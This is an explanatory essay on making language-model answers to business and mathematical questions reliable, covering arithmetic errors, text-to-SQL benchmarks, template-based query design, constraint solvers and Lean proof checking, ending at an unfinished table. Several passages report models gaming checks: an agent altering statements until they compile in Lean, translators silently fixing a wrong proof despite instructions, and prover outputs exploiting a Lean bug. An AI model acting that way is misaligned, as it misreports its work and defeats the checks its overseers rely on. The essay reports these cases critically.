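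Two kinds of mistakes accounted for 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors, 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's and 62.9% of GPT-5's. One is misalignment, in which the model shifts one of the numbers sideways. For 555,555 + 123,456, shifting the first number one place left gives 5,679,006 instead of 679,011. GPT-5 did better when the number of digits was a multiple of three, probably because its tokenizer cuts numbers into groups of three digits from the left. It splits 1234567 into 123, 456 and 7, so each group's place value depends on the number's length.

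The other mistake is carrying a 1 when a column adds up to 9, or failing to carry when it adds up to 10. Bie and colleagues found that these errors occur largely independently. If a model mishandles each such column with probability p, it correctly computes a sum containing n such columns with probability (1 − p)^n. About 19% of the columns in a random sum add up to 9 or 10, so a model with p = 1% would get about 96% of 20-digit sums right, but only 83% of 100-digit sums.

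Small models struggle with much shorter numbers. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) gave five models with at most a few billion parameters 16,991 multiplication problems, none larger than a three-digit number times a four-digit one. The models had to answer without writing out their reasoning. Each model got between 25.0% and 60.8% right.

The wrong answers were often close. Those from Qwen3.5-2B differed from the correct product by only 1.1% on average. An error of that size would turn South's 2,250 into about 2,275, which few readers would question. The mistakes also followed a pattern. In 92.7% of the cases where Qwen3.5-2B got the tens digit wrong, it replaced an even digit with another even one or an odd digit with another odd one.

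The manager's question involves six amounts of three or four digits, so a large current model will almost certainly add them correctly if it picks the right ones. Code execution helps more with harder calculations or with thousands of orders. The large models in these tests date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may handle long numbers better.

Bie and colleagues also tested Gemini 2.5 Pro with a tool that runs Python code. This was the only configuration whose accuracy did not drop sharply as the numbers grew longer. The remaining errors occurred when the model did not use the tool or miscopied its result. A developer can prevent both errors by having ordinary software run every calculation and insert the result into the answer.

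Kreitner and colleagues accept that tools calculate correctly but call them "crutches". The model has to recognise that it needs a calculation, write it out and wait for the result, and it can't use the intermediate figures in its internal computation. They propose representing each number as a single token built from its binary digits. With this encoding, even small models learned to do basic arithmetic almost perfectly. That could make models much faster at scientific work, but they would still make some errors, and a company that already has a database would gain little.

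### Program-aided reasoning

The idea of having a model write code for its calculations goes back to program-aided language models, which Gao and colleagues introduced in 2022. The model writes the steps of its solution as a program, and a Python interpreter runs it. For the manager's question, the program might be:

```python
north = 1200 + 950
south = 1800 + 450
east = 700 + 1100
share = south / (north + south + east)
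```

The interpreter does the arithmetic correctly, but the model typed in the amounts. If the model writes `south = 1800` and forgets O5, the interpreter will add up an incomplete list, and North will come first. The SQL query above reads the amounts from the table, so it can leave out an order only if its conditions or join exclude it. When the data are already in a table, a program should read them from there too.

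A program can also misrepresent the problem. In *eMoT*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2026) try to catch this by producing two answers, one from the model's own reasoning and one from a program that the model writes. If the answers agree, the system accepts them. If they differ, the system gives both to the model to determine the final answer.

This can correct the answer when the program misrepresents the problem, but it also lets the model replace a correct result with a wrong one. Agreement is weak evidence of correctness when the same model produces both answers. If it misses "Q3" both times, both answers will be North with 4,150.

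### Text-to-SQL on company databases

Researchers usually measure text-to-SQL by execution accuracy. They run the model's query and a human-written reference query, and count the model's query as correct if the results match. On Spider, an older benchmark with databases on many subjects, the best systems score around 90%.

Company databases have proved much harder. Spider 2.0 uses databases from real industrial applications, many with more than a thousand columns. Wu (2026), in *Never the Number*, reports that when Spider 2.0 came out, an agent built on a leading reasoning model solved 21.3% of its tasks, compared with 91.2% on the original Spider. On BEAVER, which draws its questions from the query logs of private companies, models without special adaptation scored close to zero. Giving them the correct tables and columns as hints raised the best score only to a few per cent.

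Questions about such databases often require joining many tables and combining several totals, and the model has never seen the company's private schema in training. It may pick the wrong table or column, or miss an assumption that employees take for granted. For example, if the company's financial year starts in October, its Q3 runs from April to June. A query for Q3 orders that covers July to September would add them up correctly but for the wrong months.

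Scores on Spider 2.0 have since risen a great deal, though the recent figures are hard to compare. *Boundary-Aware NL2SQL* (Tian, Shen and colleagues, 2026) cites 84.10% for a system called ByteBrain-Agent but doesn't state which version of the benchmark it used. Interfaze, a company that sells its own models, reports much lower scores for one version in its ranking *Spider-2.0-Lite*. Its own model comes first with 52.9%, followed by Claude Sonnet 5 with 50.6%, while Gemini 3.8 Flash scores 46.7%.

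Part of the gap may come from how much work the systems do for each question. An agent can explore the database, run a trial query, read the error message and try again. Tian and colleagues cite a separate benchmark in which data agents took between 178 and 1,015 seconds (about 3 to 17 minutes) per question. That may be acceptable for a quarterly report, but it's slow for a conversation. Even at 84% accuracy, about one question in six gets a wrong result, and the manager can't tell from the answers which ones are wrong.

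### Errors in the reference answers

A benchmark score is reliable only if the reference queries are correct, and many of these are wrong. Jin and Zhu (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, examined 498 questions from BIRD, another widely used benchmark, and all 121 questions from a version of Spider 2.0 whose reference queries were public. An AI agent first ran test queries and flagged suspicious examples. SQL experts then checked these and looked for similar errors elsewhere. They found problems in 52.8% of the BIRD questions and 62.8% of the Spider 2.0 questions.

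Some benchmark questions have faulty reference queries, and a model that answers them correctly is marked wrong if its result differs from the reference. One Spider 2.0 question is about the weather within five kilometres of latitude 26.75 and longitude 51.5, a point in the Persian Gulf, but the reference query swaps the coordinates and searches an area in Ukraine. In BIRD, the reference query for a question about pupils in grades 1 to 12 also includes kindergarten.

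The total also includes questions that are merely ambiguous, so not all of these reference queries are wrong. Other audits of BIRD have found fewer problems, including an earlier audit of the same questions that put the rate at 32.3%. *MCI-SQL* (2026) describes a 15-day check of BIRD's full development set that corrected 412 of the 1,534 examples, about 27%. Even the lowest estimate is far too high for comparing systems whose scores differ by a few points.

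Jin and Zhu measured the effect by correcting 100 randomly chosen BIRD questions and running 16 published systems on both versions. Relative to the original scores, the changes ranged from a 7% fall to a 31% rise. One system, CHESS, went from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to first. The correlation between the old and new rankings was only 0.32, too weak to distinguish from chance with 16 systems, so the original ranking was a poor basis for choosing a system.

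The maintainers of Spider 2.0 updated its reference queries in October 2025, and Jin and Zhu audited an earlier version. Newer scores may therefore be based on better reference answers, but they may not be comparable with older ones.

These audits also show that people find the translation difficult. The most common SQL error *MCI-SQL* found was a query whose logic did not match its question. The annotators who wrote those queries knew SQL and had time to check their work, yet they made the same type of mistake as a model that omits the quarter filter.

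### Why the same pipeline works for one model and fails for another

Formalisation means translating ordinary language into a query, a program or a logical formula. It is easier to test how much depends on this step when the problems have undisputed answers and a program always solves them once they are correctly translated. In *Resource-Aware Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning for Local Small Language Models*, Ramírez and Alvarez (2026) ran such a test on two models small enough to fit on a laptop.

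The problems are ordering puzzles. Suppose there are three books in a row, with the red one to the left of the blue one and the green one third from the left. The model translates this into before(red, blue) and position(green, 3), and notes which words each constraint came from. A checking program looks for constraints that don't fit the text and repairs certain common mistakes, such as unusual notation or two books in the wrong order. A solver then tries every possible order and returns one that satisfies all the constraints, which in this case can only be red, blue, green.

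Given correct translations of 120 puzzles, the solver got all of them right. With translations from the two models, the results were very different:

| | Qwen3-4B | Gemma-3n-E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct when the model answers directly | 31.7% | 35.0% |
| Correct with the solver but no repairs | 27.5% | 10.8% |
| Correct with the full pipeline | 93.3% | 37.5% |
| Translations that the solver could run | 98.3% | 100% |
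| Constraints correctly captured after repairs | 98.2% | 49.6% |

The models were about equally good at answering directly, and the full pipeline used the same prompt and solver for both. But after repairs, Qwen's translations contained almost all of the constraints, while Gemma's contained only half. If a translation leaves out before(red, blue), two orders remain possible, and the solver may return the wrong one without reporting a problem. This is how all of Gemma's translations could run even though most of its answers were wrong.

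Qwen also needed the repairs. Before them, its translations captured only 47.5% of the constraints, and using the solver gave slightly worse results than letting the model answer directly. Evidently, the repair program could detect most of Qwen's mistakes but missed many of Gemma's, since repairs raised the share of constraints that Gemma's translations captured only from 29.3% to 49.6%.

Checking each constraint against the text would not have revealed the missing ones. Almost 99% of the constraints that Gemma produced pointed to real passages in the puzzle, but this check covers only constraints that are present. In the same way, checking every condition in an SQL query won't reveal that the quarter filter is missing. Ramírez and Alvarez could measure omissions because they had a correct translation of every puzzle, but a company answering a new question has no correct translation to compare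 against.

The method also adds work that easy problems don't need. On another set of puzzles, Qwen got 85.0% right by answering directly and 81.7% through the pipeline. A third model, Phi-4-mini-reasoning, fell from 18.3% to 4.2% on the same kind of puzzle. Developers who switch language models therefore have to test the translation again, even if the rest of the system stays the same.

### Questions that need a clarification or a refusal

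Some questions can be correctly translated into more than one query. "Which region sold the most in Q3?" could refer to the amount sold or the number of orders. South sold the largest amount, but all three regions had the same number of orders, so a query that counts orders and returns only the top row will pick a region arbitrarily. The system should ask the manager which meaning is intended, or at least state which one it used.

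Models often fail to do this. Tian and colleagues, who work for the carmaker Li Auto, built a test of 1,262 business questions. About half call for an SQL query and half for a clarifying question or a refusal. They made some questions ambiguous by replacing a date with "recently" or a province with "northern province". For others, they removed a necessary field from the database description or asked for a measure that the company had never defined. The table shows the share of responses that were correct:

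| Model | Standard questions | Ambiguous | Missing field | Undefined measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 60.56% | 16.13% | 18.64% | 87.50% |
| GPT-5 | 46.48% | 5.56% | 13.79% | 70.49% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 52.69% | 0% | 0% | 10.34% |
| BAR-SQL | 90.75% | 94.51% | 93.31% | 92.27% |

BAR-SQL, the researchers' own model, has only 1.7 billion parameters, but the comparison heavily favours it. It was trained on about 20,000 examples from the same process that produced the test, and its reinforcement learning stage rewarded suitable refusals and clarifying questions as well as correct queries. GPT-4o also judged whether each written response matched a reference, so a sensible clarifying question could be marked wrong if it differed from the reference. The general models' low scores still suggest that developers can't count on a model to ask for clarification without training or testing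 it to do so.

Execution accuracy gives developers no reason to make a model refuse rather than answer wrongly, because both score zero. According to Wu, TrustSQL, a 2024 benchmark, weighs correct answers against wrong ones using a penalty that the user chooses. A hospital could choose a high penalty, while someone exploring old sales data could choose a low one.

Under the scoring rule from Kalai and colleagues, which deducts k points for each wrong answer, the size of the penalty can change which system ranks higher. Suppose one system answers all of 100 questions and gets 85 right, while another answers only 60, all correctly, and declines the rest. The first scores 85 − 15k and the second scores 60, so the second wins when k exceeds about 1.7. With a penalty of 10 points, the first scores −65.

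A system can estimate how likely its query is to be correct and decline to answer when the estimate is low. Wu calls this statistical abstention. It depends on an estimate that may itself be wrong. The alternative is structural abstention, in which the system can express only questions that somebody has prepared it to answer.

### Keeping the model away from the number

Wu bases this alternative on a system that answered sales staff's questions at Apple, where Wu led its development between 2021 and 2024. The central rule is that a component that can fabricate may influence which question the system answers, but never which value it returns. For the manager's question, the design would work like this:

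1. A language model extracts what the manager has specified, such as sales, region and Q3. It must leave everything else blank.
2. If something is missing, the model asks for it. Here it might ask whether "most" refers to the amount or the number of orders.
3. An ordinary program compares the request with a list of question templates that people have written in advance. It returns a matching template or reports a failure. It may not settle for something close.
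4. The system shows the manager the complete question: "Which region had the highest sales amount in Q3, and what was its share of the total for that quarter?" It continues only if the manager confirms it.
5. A compiler, also an ordinary program, turns the template and its values into SQL. The same question always produces the same query.
6. The database runs the query, and the system puts the result into a sentence.

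If the model mistakes Q3 for Q2 in the first step, the question in step 4 will contain "Q2", and the manager can correct it. In ordinary text-to-SQL, the same mistake would be in a query that the manager never sees. The model also can't forget the quarter filter, because the person who wrote the template included it.

The list of templates can also expose questions that have no correct answer as worded. In one of Wu's examples, a user asks for phone sales at two classes of store in one city, but some stores belong to both classes, so adding the two totals would count their sales twice. The system finds no template for the combination and prompts the user to take one class at a time. A model writing SQL might return the double-counted total, which would look plausible.

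Wu allows a language model to phrase the reply in the last step, but a model that writes the whole sentence can miscopy the figure, as Gemini did in the addition test. The guarantee holds only if ordinary software inserts the number and nothing rewrites it afterwards. Wu's own system answered standard questions by filling in a template with the result.

### What the user's confirmation can catch

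NaLIR, a database interface from 2014, showed users how it had interpreted their question and let them correct it before it answered. Wu estimates that confirming an interpretation takes a user two seconds, and considers this the only way for someone who can't read SQL to check what a figure refers to.

The check works only if the wording includes every choice that affects the answer, in terms the user understands. "Sales by region in Q3" leaves open whether the figures include cancelled orders or tax. Wu warns that in financial reporting, a confirmation that omits the accounting basis is worse than none, because it gives false assurance. But listing ten conditions makes people more likely to click "yes" without reading them, and Wu acknowledges that users may confirm carelessly.

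In this design, the confirmed sentence and the query come from the same template, and a person who knows the database has checked that they match. If a model writes both instead, the manager may confirm a sentence that mentions Q3 while the SQL query has no quarter filter. The confirmation then shows that the model understood the question, but not that it translated the question into SQL correctly.

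A mistake in a template is harder for users to catch. If its author forgets the quarter filter, everyone who asks the question will confirm a correct sentence but receive the wrong answer, North with 4,150, until somebody notices the error. However, experts can review a fixed list of templates before anyone uses it, which they can't do with queries that a model writes on demand. Correcting a template once also fixes all later answers that use it.

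### What the guarantee costs

The main drawback is limited coverage. If the manager asks which region has grown fastest since Q2 and nobody has written a template for growth, the system must decline to answer, even though the database contains the answer. It can suggest the closest questions it supports. Wu's system had a few thousand templates. The first few hundred covered most of what people asked, but the remaining questions were varied and rarely asked.

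Building the fixed part of the system took about a year. The system then ran for roughly two years, which shows that the design can work in a large company. Wu excluded all data on its accuracy, speed and use from the report. The team also never recorded how many requests the system answered directly, how many needed further questions and how many it declined. Without those figures, nobody can compare the system's loss of coverage with the error rate of a text-to-SQL model.

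Wu also acknowledges that nobody has tested the central claim that users are better off with errors they can see. A test would give the same questions to this system and to one that generates queries, and count how often users notice a wrong answer. The argument for the design is still strong where its guarantee applies, because the model can't invent a value that comes straight from the database. But how often users confirm the wrong question is still unknown.

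The developers at Apple later switched to an agent that looks up names and dates with tools and then writes its own SQL. Wu sees this as support for the design, because the database still did the arithmetic and the agent left a record of its steps. But a model that writes the query influences the value, so the new system gave up the central rule that the model must not do so, in exchange for broader coverage. In Wu's own comparison, such an agent fails by giving fluent wrong answers.

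Wu gives three conditions under which the trade makes sense: users can't or won't inspect the query, they mostly ask the same types of questions, and a wrong answer does more harm than a refusal. Reporting the company's quarterly sales totals meets all three. Investigating why sales fell in the East meets none, because the analyst can read the SQL and each question depends on the last answer. A model that writes queries is better for that work.

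A company can combine the two by sending every question that matches a template through the compiler and letting a model write SQL for the rest. It doesn't need a confidence estimate to choose between them, because a question either matches or it doesn't. The interface then has to show which figures came from a reviewed template and which came from an unchecked query. Wu considers this an open problem, since a warning on some answers could make users distrust all of them.

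## Checking answers with a solver or a proof checker

The company can test an answer's figures against rules that correct figures must satisfy, whichever program computed them. For instance, a spreadsheet formula can check that the regional totals add up to the overall total and that the region named as the winner has the highest total.

Suppose a query omits the quarter filter and returns 4,150 for North, 2,250 for South and 1,800 for East. The answer is wrong, but it passes both tests because the figures add up to 8,200, the overall total from the same query, and North's is the highest. If the accounts department knows from bank receipts that Q3 sales were 6,200, comparing the two totals exposes the error. The difference of 2,000 is exactly the amount of order O6, which hints at the cause.

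| Error | Regions add up to the stated total | Named region is the highest | Stated total is 6,200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No quarter filter | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| O5 missing | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| No quarter filter on the overall total | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| O5 assigned to customer C1 | Pass | Pass | Pass |

Checking the sum and the winner tests consistency, or whether the figures can all be true together. Comparing the total with the bank receipts tests correctness, because the receipts come from outside the answer. Even this comparison can't detect the error in the last row, since moving O5 from South to North leaves the total unchanged. To catch that error, the company would need another outside figure, such as the receipts from customer C3.

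Pareschi (2026), in *From Dependency to Compositionality*, proposes a similar division for text written by language models. A parser would first turn each sentence into a logical formula, which would expose structural faults. A separate step would then check the formula against outside sources of knowledge.

### How a constraint solver works

When there are many rules, a person can't easily see whether a set of statements contains a contradiction. A constraint solver is a program that searches for values that make every statement true. Suppose a report gives East's sales as 1,800 and South's as 2,250 and names North as the winner, and the company knows the Q3 total. With N, S and E for the regional totals, the solver receives

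1. N + S + E = 6,200
2. E = 1,800
3. S = 2,250
4. N > S

Putting the figures for East and South into the first line gives N = 2,150, but the last line requires N to be above 2,250. No values satisfy all four statements, so the solver reports that the set is unsatisfiable. If we remove any one statement, the rest can be true together. Without the known total, for example, N can be 4,150, which is the wrong answer from the query without a quarter filter.

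Real rules often contain alternatives, such as "an order is either paid or cancelled". The solver assumes one alternative and works out what follows. If it reaches a contradiction, it records the failed combination so that it never repeats it, then goes back and tries another alternative. A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver combines this search with procedures for arithmetic and other types of data.

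A solver can also test whether an answer must be true given the facts, by adding the answer's negation to them and checking for a contradiction. Suppose the company knows only the total of 6,200 and East's 1,800. South may have sold more than North (2,250 against 2,150, for example) or less (2,100 against 2,300). A system that accepts every answer it can't refute would accept both "South sold more" and "North sold more", though neither follows from the facts.

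A checker is sound if every answer it accepts obeys the rules, and complete if it accepts every answer that obeys them. Either property is easy to achieve alone, since a checker that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete. For sums like those above, a solver can have both. But when the rules multiply unknown whole numbers together, no program can settle every question, so a solver sometimes returns "unknown" or runs out of time. A system that treats "unknown" as a rejection remains sound but is no longer complete.

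Language models that judge answers, such as the step checkers developers use in training, can accept wrong ones. *Position* (2026) argues that even strong learned checkers accept too many wrong answers to keep violations below 1%, and that the final check should therefore always be symbolic.

### Translating text into logic

Before a solver can check a written claim, somebody has to express the claim and the rules in the solver's language. In 2023, two research systems used a language model to do this. Logic-LM had the model translate a problem into logical formulas, ran a solver on them, and returned any error messages to the model so it could revise the formulas. SatLM had the model list the constraints in a problem and used the solver to find the steps to the answer, whereas a program-aided model must write the steps itself.

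The solver reasons exactly in both designs, but it starts from whatever the model wrote. As with the ordering puzzles, it can't apply a constraint that the translation leaves out.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a check of this type for company chatbots. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* explains that a customer's policy consists of logical rules, a list of variables and, optionally, custom data types. A rule in a personnel policy might require 12 months of service for parental leave. If the chatbot tells an employee with eight months that she qualifies, the system would translate this into "months = 8" and "qualifies = true", and the solver would find a contradiction with the rule.

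AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) advertises "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses", and AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026) repeats the 99% figure. "Up to" makes this a best case, and the figure doesn't measure how many wrong responses get through, since a checker that approved everything would detect all the correct ones. AWS's promise of mathematical rigour can apply only to the solver. The remaining errors presumably come mostly from translating text into logic, which the solver's proofs don't cover.

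According to AWS, the check also ignores text unrelated to the policy and validates the rest exactly as it receives it. An invented sales figure would go unchecked if the policy had no variable for sales. If the employee had wrongly claimed 14 months of service, the solver would still use 14.

Some systems write formal rules without enforcing them. *VERAFI* (2025), an AI agent for financial questions, has a language model translate financial requirements into a solver's language and puts the resulting rules into the agent's prompt. This may improve the answers, but the agent can still break a rule because no solver checks what it writes.

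### What Lean certifies

Solvers can handle arithmetic rules and eligibility conditions, but most of mathematics requires long arguments that no solver can find automatically. A proof assistant is a program that checks such arguments after somebody has written them in a formal language. Lean is the one AI developers use most. Its core, called the kernel, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the previous steps and the axioms. If an author leaves a gap by writing the keyword "sorry", Lean warns that the proof is incomplete.

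*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) stresses that this certainty is narrow. The kernel verifies that a proof proves the formal statement, but it can't check whether that statement matches what its author meant. For example, Lean will certify that 4,150 + 2,250 + 1,800 = 8,200, but this doesn't show the manager which region sold the most in Q3.

Small changes in wording can make a formal statement false, or true but worthless. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives the example of the theorem that a continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. One plausible Lean version omits the requirement that the set be nonempty, which makes the statement false. Another reverses the order of "there is" and "for every". The same reversal would turn "there is a region that sold at least as much as every region" into "for every region, there is a region that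 sold at least as much". The second sentence is always true, because each region sold at least as much as itself, so a proof of it would compile without identifying the top-selling region.

Some of Lean's conventions also differ from those of ordinary mathematics. Lean gives every division and subtraction a value, so 2/0 is 0, and 2 − 3 is 0 if both are treated as natural numbers (whole numbers from zero up). If a company formalised profit as sales minus costs in natural numbers, a year with sales of 2,000 and costs of 3,000 would show a profit of 0, and Lean could prove that the company never makes a loss.

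Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checkers for such faults on 13 versions of five popular benchmarks, about 10,000 problems in total. The checkers raised 4,833 warnings, 398 of which came with a mechanical proof that something was wrong, such as a counterexample to the supposed theorem or contradictory assumptions. Neither number gives an error rate, because several of the benchmarks are copies of others and many warnings may be false alarms. Correcting the faults raised some provers' scores and lowered others.

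The software around the kernel can fail too. Versions of Lean before 4.20.0 had a bug that let a proof search command report success without the kernel checking the theorem. At least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained by reinforcement learning to write Lean proofs, relied on this bug. The Lean community has since fixed it and released a stricter checking program.

### How often formalisations are wrong

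Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, measured how often a translation into Lean compiles but doesn't state the original claim. They asked several systems to translate 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean, without proofs. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro graded every translation that compiled, and the team accepted those that both models gave at least 9 out of 10. GPT-5.2 was the only judge for two models released later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The last column shows how many of the rejected translations were also judged wrong on review, by humans for the GPT-5.2 agent and by newer language models for the other systems.

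| System | Compiled | Accepted | Rejections that were real errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, one attempt | 23.8% | 19.8% | 7 of 9 |
| GPT-5.2 agent | 87.2% | 57.7% | 54 of 67 |
| GPT-6 Astra, one attempt | 94.3% | 83.3% | 1 of 25 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, one attempt | 96.0% | 83.3% | 3 of 29 |

The agent could search for definitions, request a draft from a specialised model, and revise its translation after reading Lean's error messages. It produced translations that compiled for far more statements than GPT-5.2 did in one attempt, but at least 54 of the 198 that compiled (27%) had a different meaning from the original statement. One of them included a condition that was supposed to apply to every loop in a region, but the rest of the condition never mentioned the loop, so it was always true.

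Zhang and colleagues traced most of the problem to the error messages. On average, access to them raised the share of translations that compiled by 49.3 percentage points, but raised the share the judges accepted by only 27.2 points. A model can remove an error message by fixing the translation or by changing the claim into something that compiles in Lean. Taking many steps is a warning sign. When the agent had access to error messages, the judges accepted 82.9% of its translations after one or two steps but only 11.5% after 19 to 24 steps.

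The newer models made far fewer detectable mistakes, but the table doesn't give their true error rates, because nobody reviewed the translations that GPT-5.2 accepted. An expert reviewed 70 of the older agent's accepted translations and found that 3 were wrong. The textbooks are also public, so the newer models may have seen the statements in training. Opus 5.5 also helped review its own translations.

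Better translators also make a judge's rejections less informative. Let e be the share of compiling translations that are wrong, f the share of correct ones that the judge rejects, and m the share of wrong ones that it accepts. The share of rejections that are real errors is then

e(1 − m) / (e(1 − m) + (1 − e)f)

With f and m both at 10%, 79% of the rejected translations are wrong if a system gets 30% of its translations wrong, but only 8% are if it gets 1% wrong. In the second case, people reviewing the rejections would mostly be looking at correct translations.

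People also find the comparison hard. One textbook statement concerned a set of matrices that contains the product of any two members and the inverse of each. When a matrix has no inverse, Lean's library defines its inverse as the zero matrix. A set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets the translated conditions, although the original statement did not cover it. One of three reviewers gave this translation 10 out of 10, and another gave it 2.

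Translating a proof into code that must compile can also hide the mistakes a checker is meant to catch, because the translator may correct them. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates students' proofs into Lean step by step. Experts judged that it had misrepresented only 18 of 1,038 correct steps, but 22 of 117 incorrect ones. In 12 cases, the student had made a small slip, such as multiplying matrices of incompatible sizes, and the system corrected it after Lean rejected the step, despite a prompt to preserve the student's meaning.

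In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) got the same behaviour from GPT-6 Astra. They gave it a false proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative for x ≥ −1. The statement is true, because the expression factorises as (x − 1)²(x + 1). But the proof factorised it as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong: at x = 0 this gives −1, while the original expression gives 1. When asked to write the argument in Lean, the model supplied a correct proof that compiled. The user learned that the statement was true, but nothing in the Lean code showed that the submitted proof was wrong.

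They also argue that resolving every ambiguity in mathematical prose is harder than the halting problem, which no program can solve. If so, no translator can be perfect on all texts, but we can't infer from this how often a good one will fail on ordinary textbook statements.

### OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts

OpenAI has used Lean on a much larger scale. In August 2026, it published its Astra model's solutions to ten problems that had been open for at least a decade. Quartz (2026) reports that the Lean code for all ten contained no "sorry", Lean's placeholder for an unproved step. In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, OpenAI took responsibility for the proofs' correctness.

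The next collection, which OpenAI released on 6 October, was larger and contained 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* describes them as 372 families of related results from an evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems. About 42% of the main results had a Lean formalisation, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI warned that some of the unformalised results might contain errors.

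Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction in two others that depended on it. OpenAI also revised fourteen other manuscripts. Lean catches sign errors if the formal proof follows the written one, because the faulty step doesn't compile.

These corrections don't show how many errors remain. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or repairable but thinks some contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the manuscripts without a Lean proof, which are the majority. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in his field, number theory. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that he found seven of them relevant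 and that only one had a Lean proof. Mathematicians have to check the rest by reading the arguments themselves.

A Lean proof removes much of that work, but somebody still has to check that the formal theorem and its definitions match the claim. The written paper also needs its own review. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, and released Lean code with the paper. Bastounis and colleagues compared the two and found that they differ. One lemma in the paper bounds a function using four more derivatives of the input than of the output, while the closest Lean theorem needs five, so the paper's bound is stronger than the one verified in Lean. In another place, both the bound and the method of proof differ.

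Bastounis and colleagues do not claim the paper's proof is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and OpenAI thinks its models may have found two different proofs. The mismatch therefore matters little to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, but a mathematician who wants to use the paper's lemma in new work can't rely on the Lean code to support it.

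### When written rules are feasible

A company's rules are usually much simpler than research mathematics, but the company has to state them precisely. HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Build verifiable explainability into financial services workflows* (2025), which describes the AWS product, warns that automated reasoning can't handle ambiguous situations and doesn't suit decisions that need human judgment. Suitable rules include "the lines of an invoice add up to its total" and "a Q3 order has a date from July to September". A solver can check a claim like "East had a disappointing quarter" only if somebody first defines "disappointing".

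Ramírez and Alvarez, who ran the ordering puzzles, expect their method to help only when a task has explicit constraints and the system can catch translation errors before they affect the answer. They kept the logical language small, with a fixed list of objects, so that a small model could write it. They also note that the method saves computation only if translating and checking together use less than having the model answer several times.

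Somebody who knows the business must then check the rules, because a solver can't check whether a rule gives the right dates for the company's third quarter. But it can help find unclear wording. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) has a model formalise the same requirement repeatedly and uses a solver to test whether the versions are equivalent. If they often differ in meaning, the sentence probably has more than one reading, and the solver can produce a case where the versions give different results. For "Q3 sales", this might be an order placed on 30 September and paid on 2 October. The accountant can decide whether that order counts without reading any logic. Agreement between the versions is weaker evidence, since a model can misread a sentence the same way every time.

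Reviewers also need to see what a finished rule allows. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (Vatsa, Hall and Eiers, 2025) studies the rules that decide who may use which files in a cloud system. Language models explained these rules fluently but not precisely enough to rely on. The researchers' tool computes which requests a rule permits, then uses a language model to simplify the result into a readable summary. In a test where people reviewed changes to rules, the summaries raised accuracy on the hardest part from 39% to 93%.

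Another option is to test the rules on examples. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks now include natural language test Q&A generation* (2025) announced a feature that generates test questions for a customer's policy. A person who knows the correct answers still has to judge the results, because a question generated from a faulty rule may repeat the fault.

Once experts have approved a rule, it applies to every later answer. But if the answers are in prose, the system has to translate each one into the rule's variables, and nobody reviews those translations. For the quarterly sales report, the company can avoid this translation by passing the regional totals from the database to the checker as numbers, before a language model turns them into sentences.

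## Testing a finished system and bounding its errors

A solver or a database guarantees only that its own step is correct. The company's system also includes a model that interprets the manager's question and software that writes out the answer, and a fault in either can put a wrong figure in the report. To learn how often this happens, the company has to test the whole system on questions whose answers it already knows.

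### A test procedure

Testing starts with a set of cases, each with a table, a question and the exact answer. A program can generate thousands of tables with random customers, regions and amounts, and a hand-written query can compute the answers. A second person should check that query, since Jin and Zhu found problems in more than half of the BIRD questions they examined. Many of the tables should also be ones where a common mistake leads to a wrong answer. In the company's table, a system that picks the region of the largest Q3 order, O3, correctly names South. If order O2 is raised from 950 to 1,200, North has the highest total, 2,400, and the system's answer is wrong.

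The next step is to score the answers by exact match. A program removes differences in format, such as the comma in 2,250, and then compares the region, its total and the overall total with the correct values. A 2% tolerance would accept 2,275 when the correct value is 2,250. A system that leaves out order O7 still names South but gives the wrong overall total, 5,100, so comparing only the region would miss the error.

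The tester then rewords each question. "Which region sold the most in Q3?" might become "Where was the value of third-quarter sales highest?" If the answer changes, the search may depend on particular words, or the model may be translating one version into a count of orders and the other into a sum of amounts.

The tester then reorders and relabels the records. Reversing the rows or renumbering the customers should leave the answer at South with 2,250. If it doesn't, the system's answer depends on where a record appears, for example because the model skips orders near the end of a long prompt. Swapping the names of North and South should change the answer to North with 2,250. A system that still returns South may be repeating an answer from its training data.

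Asking for a total and its parts separately can reveal a filter that the system applies to only some questions. The three regional totals for Q3 should add up to 6,200. If the system gives those totals correctly but answers 8,200 when asked for all Q3 sales, it left the quarter filter out of the last query. If it leaves the filter out every time, the figures will agree with one another, and only comparing them with the known answer will reveal the error. But rewording, permuting and adding up parts don't require known answers, so the company can also run these tests on its live data.

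Finally, the tester removes data to see whether the system abstains:

| Removed | Correct response | Response that reveals a fault |
|---|---|---|
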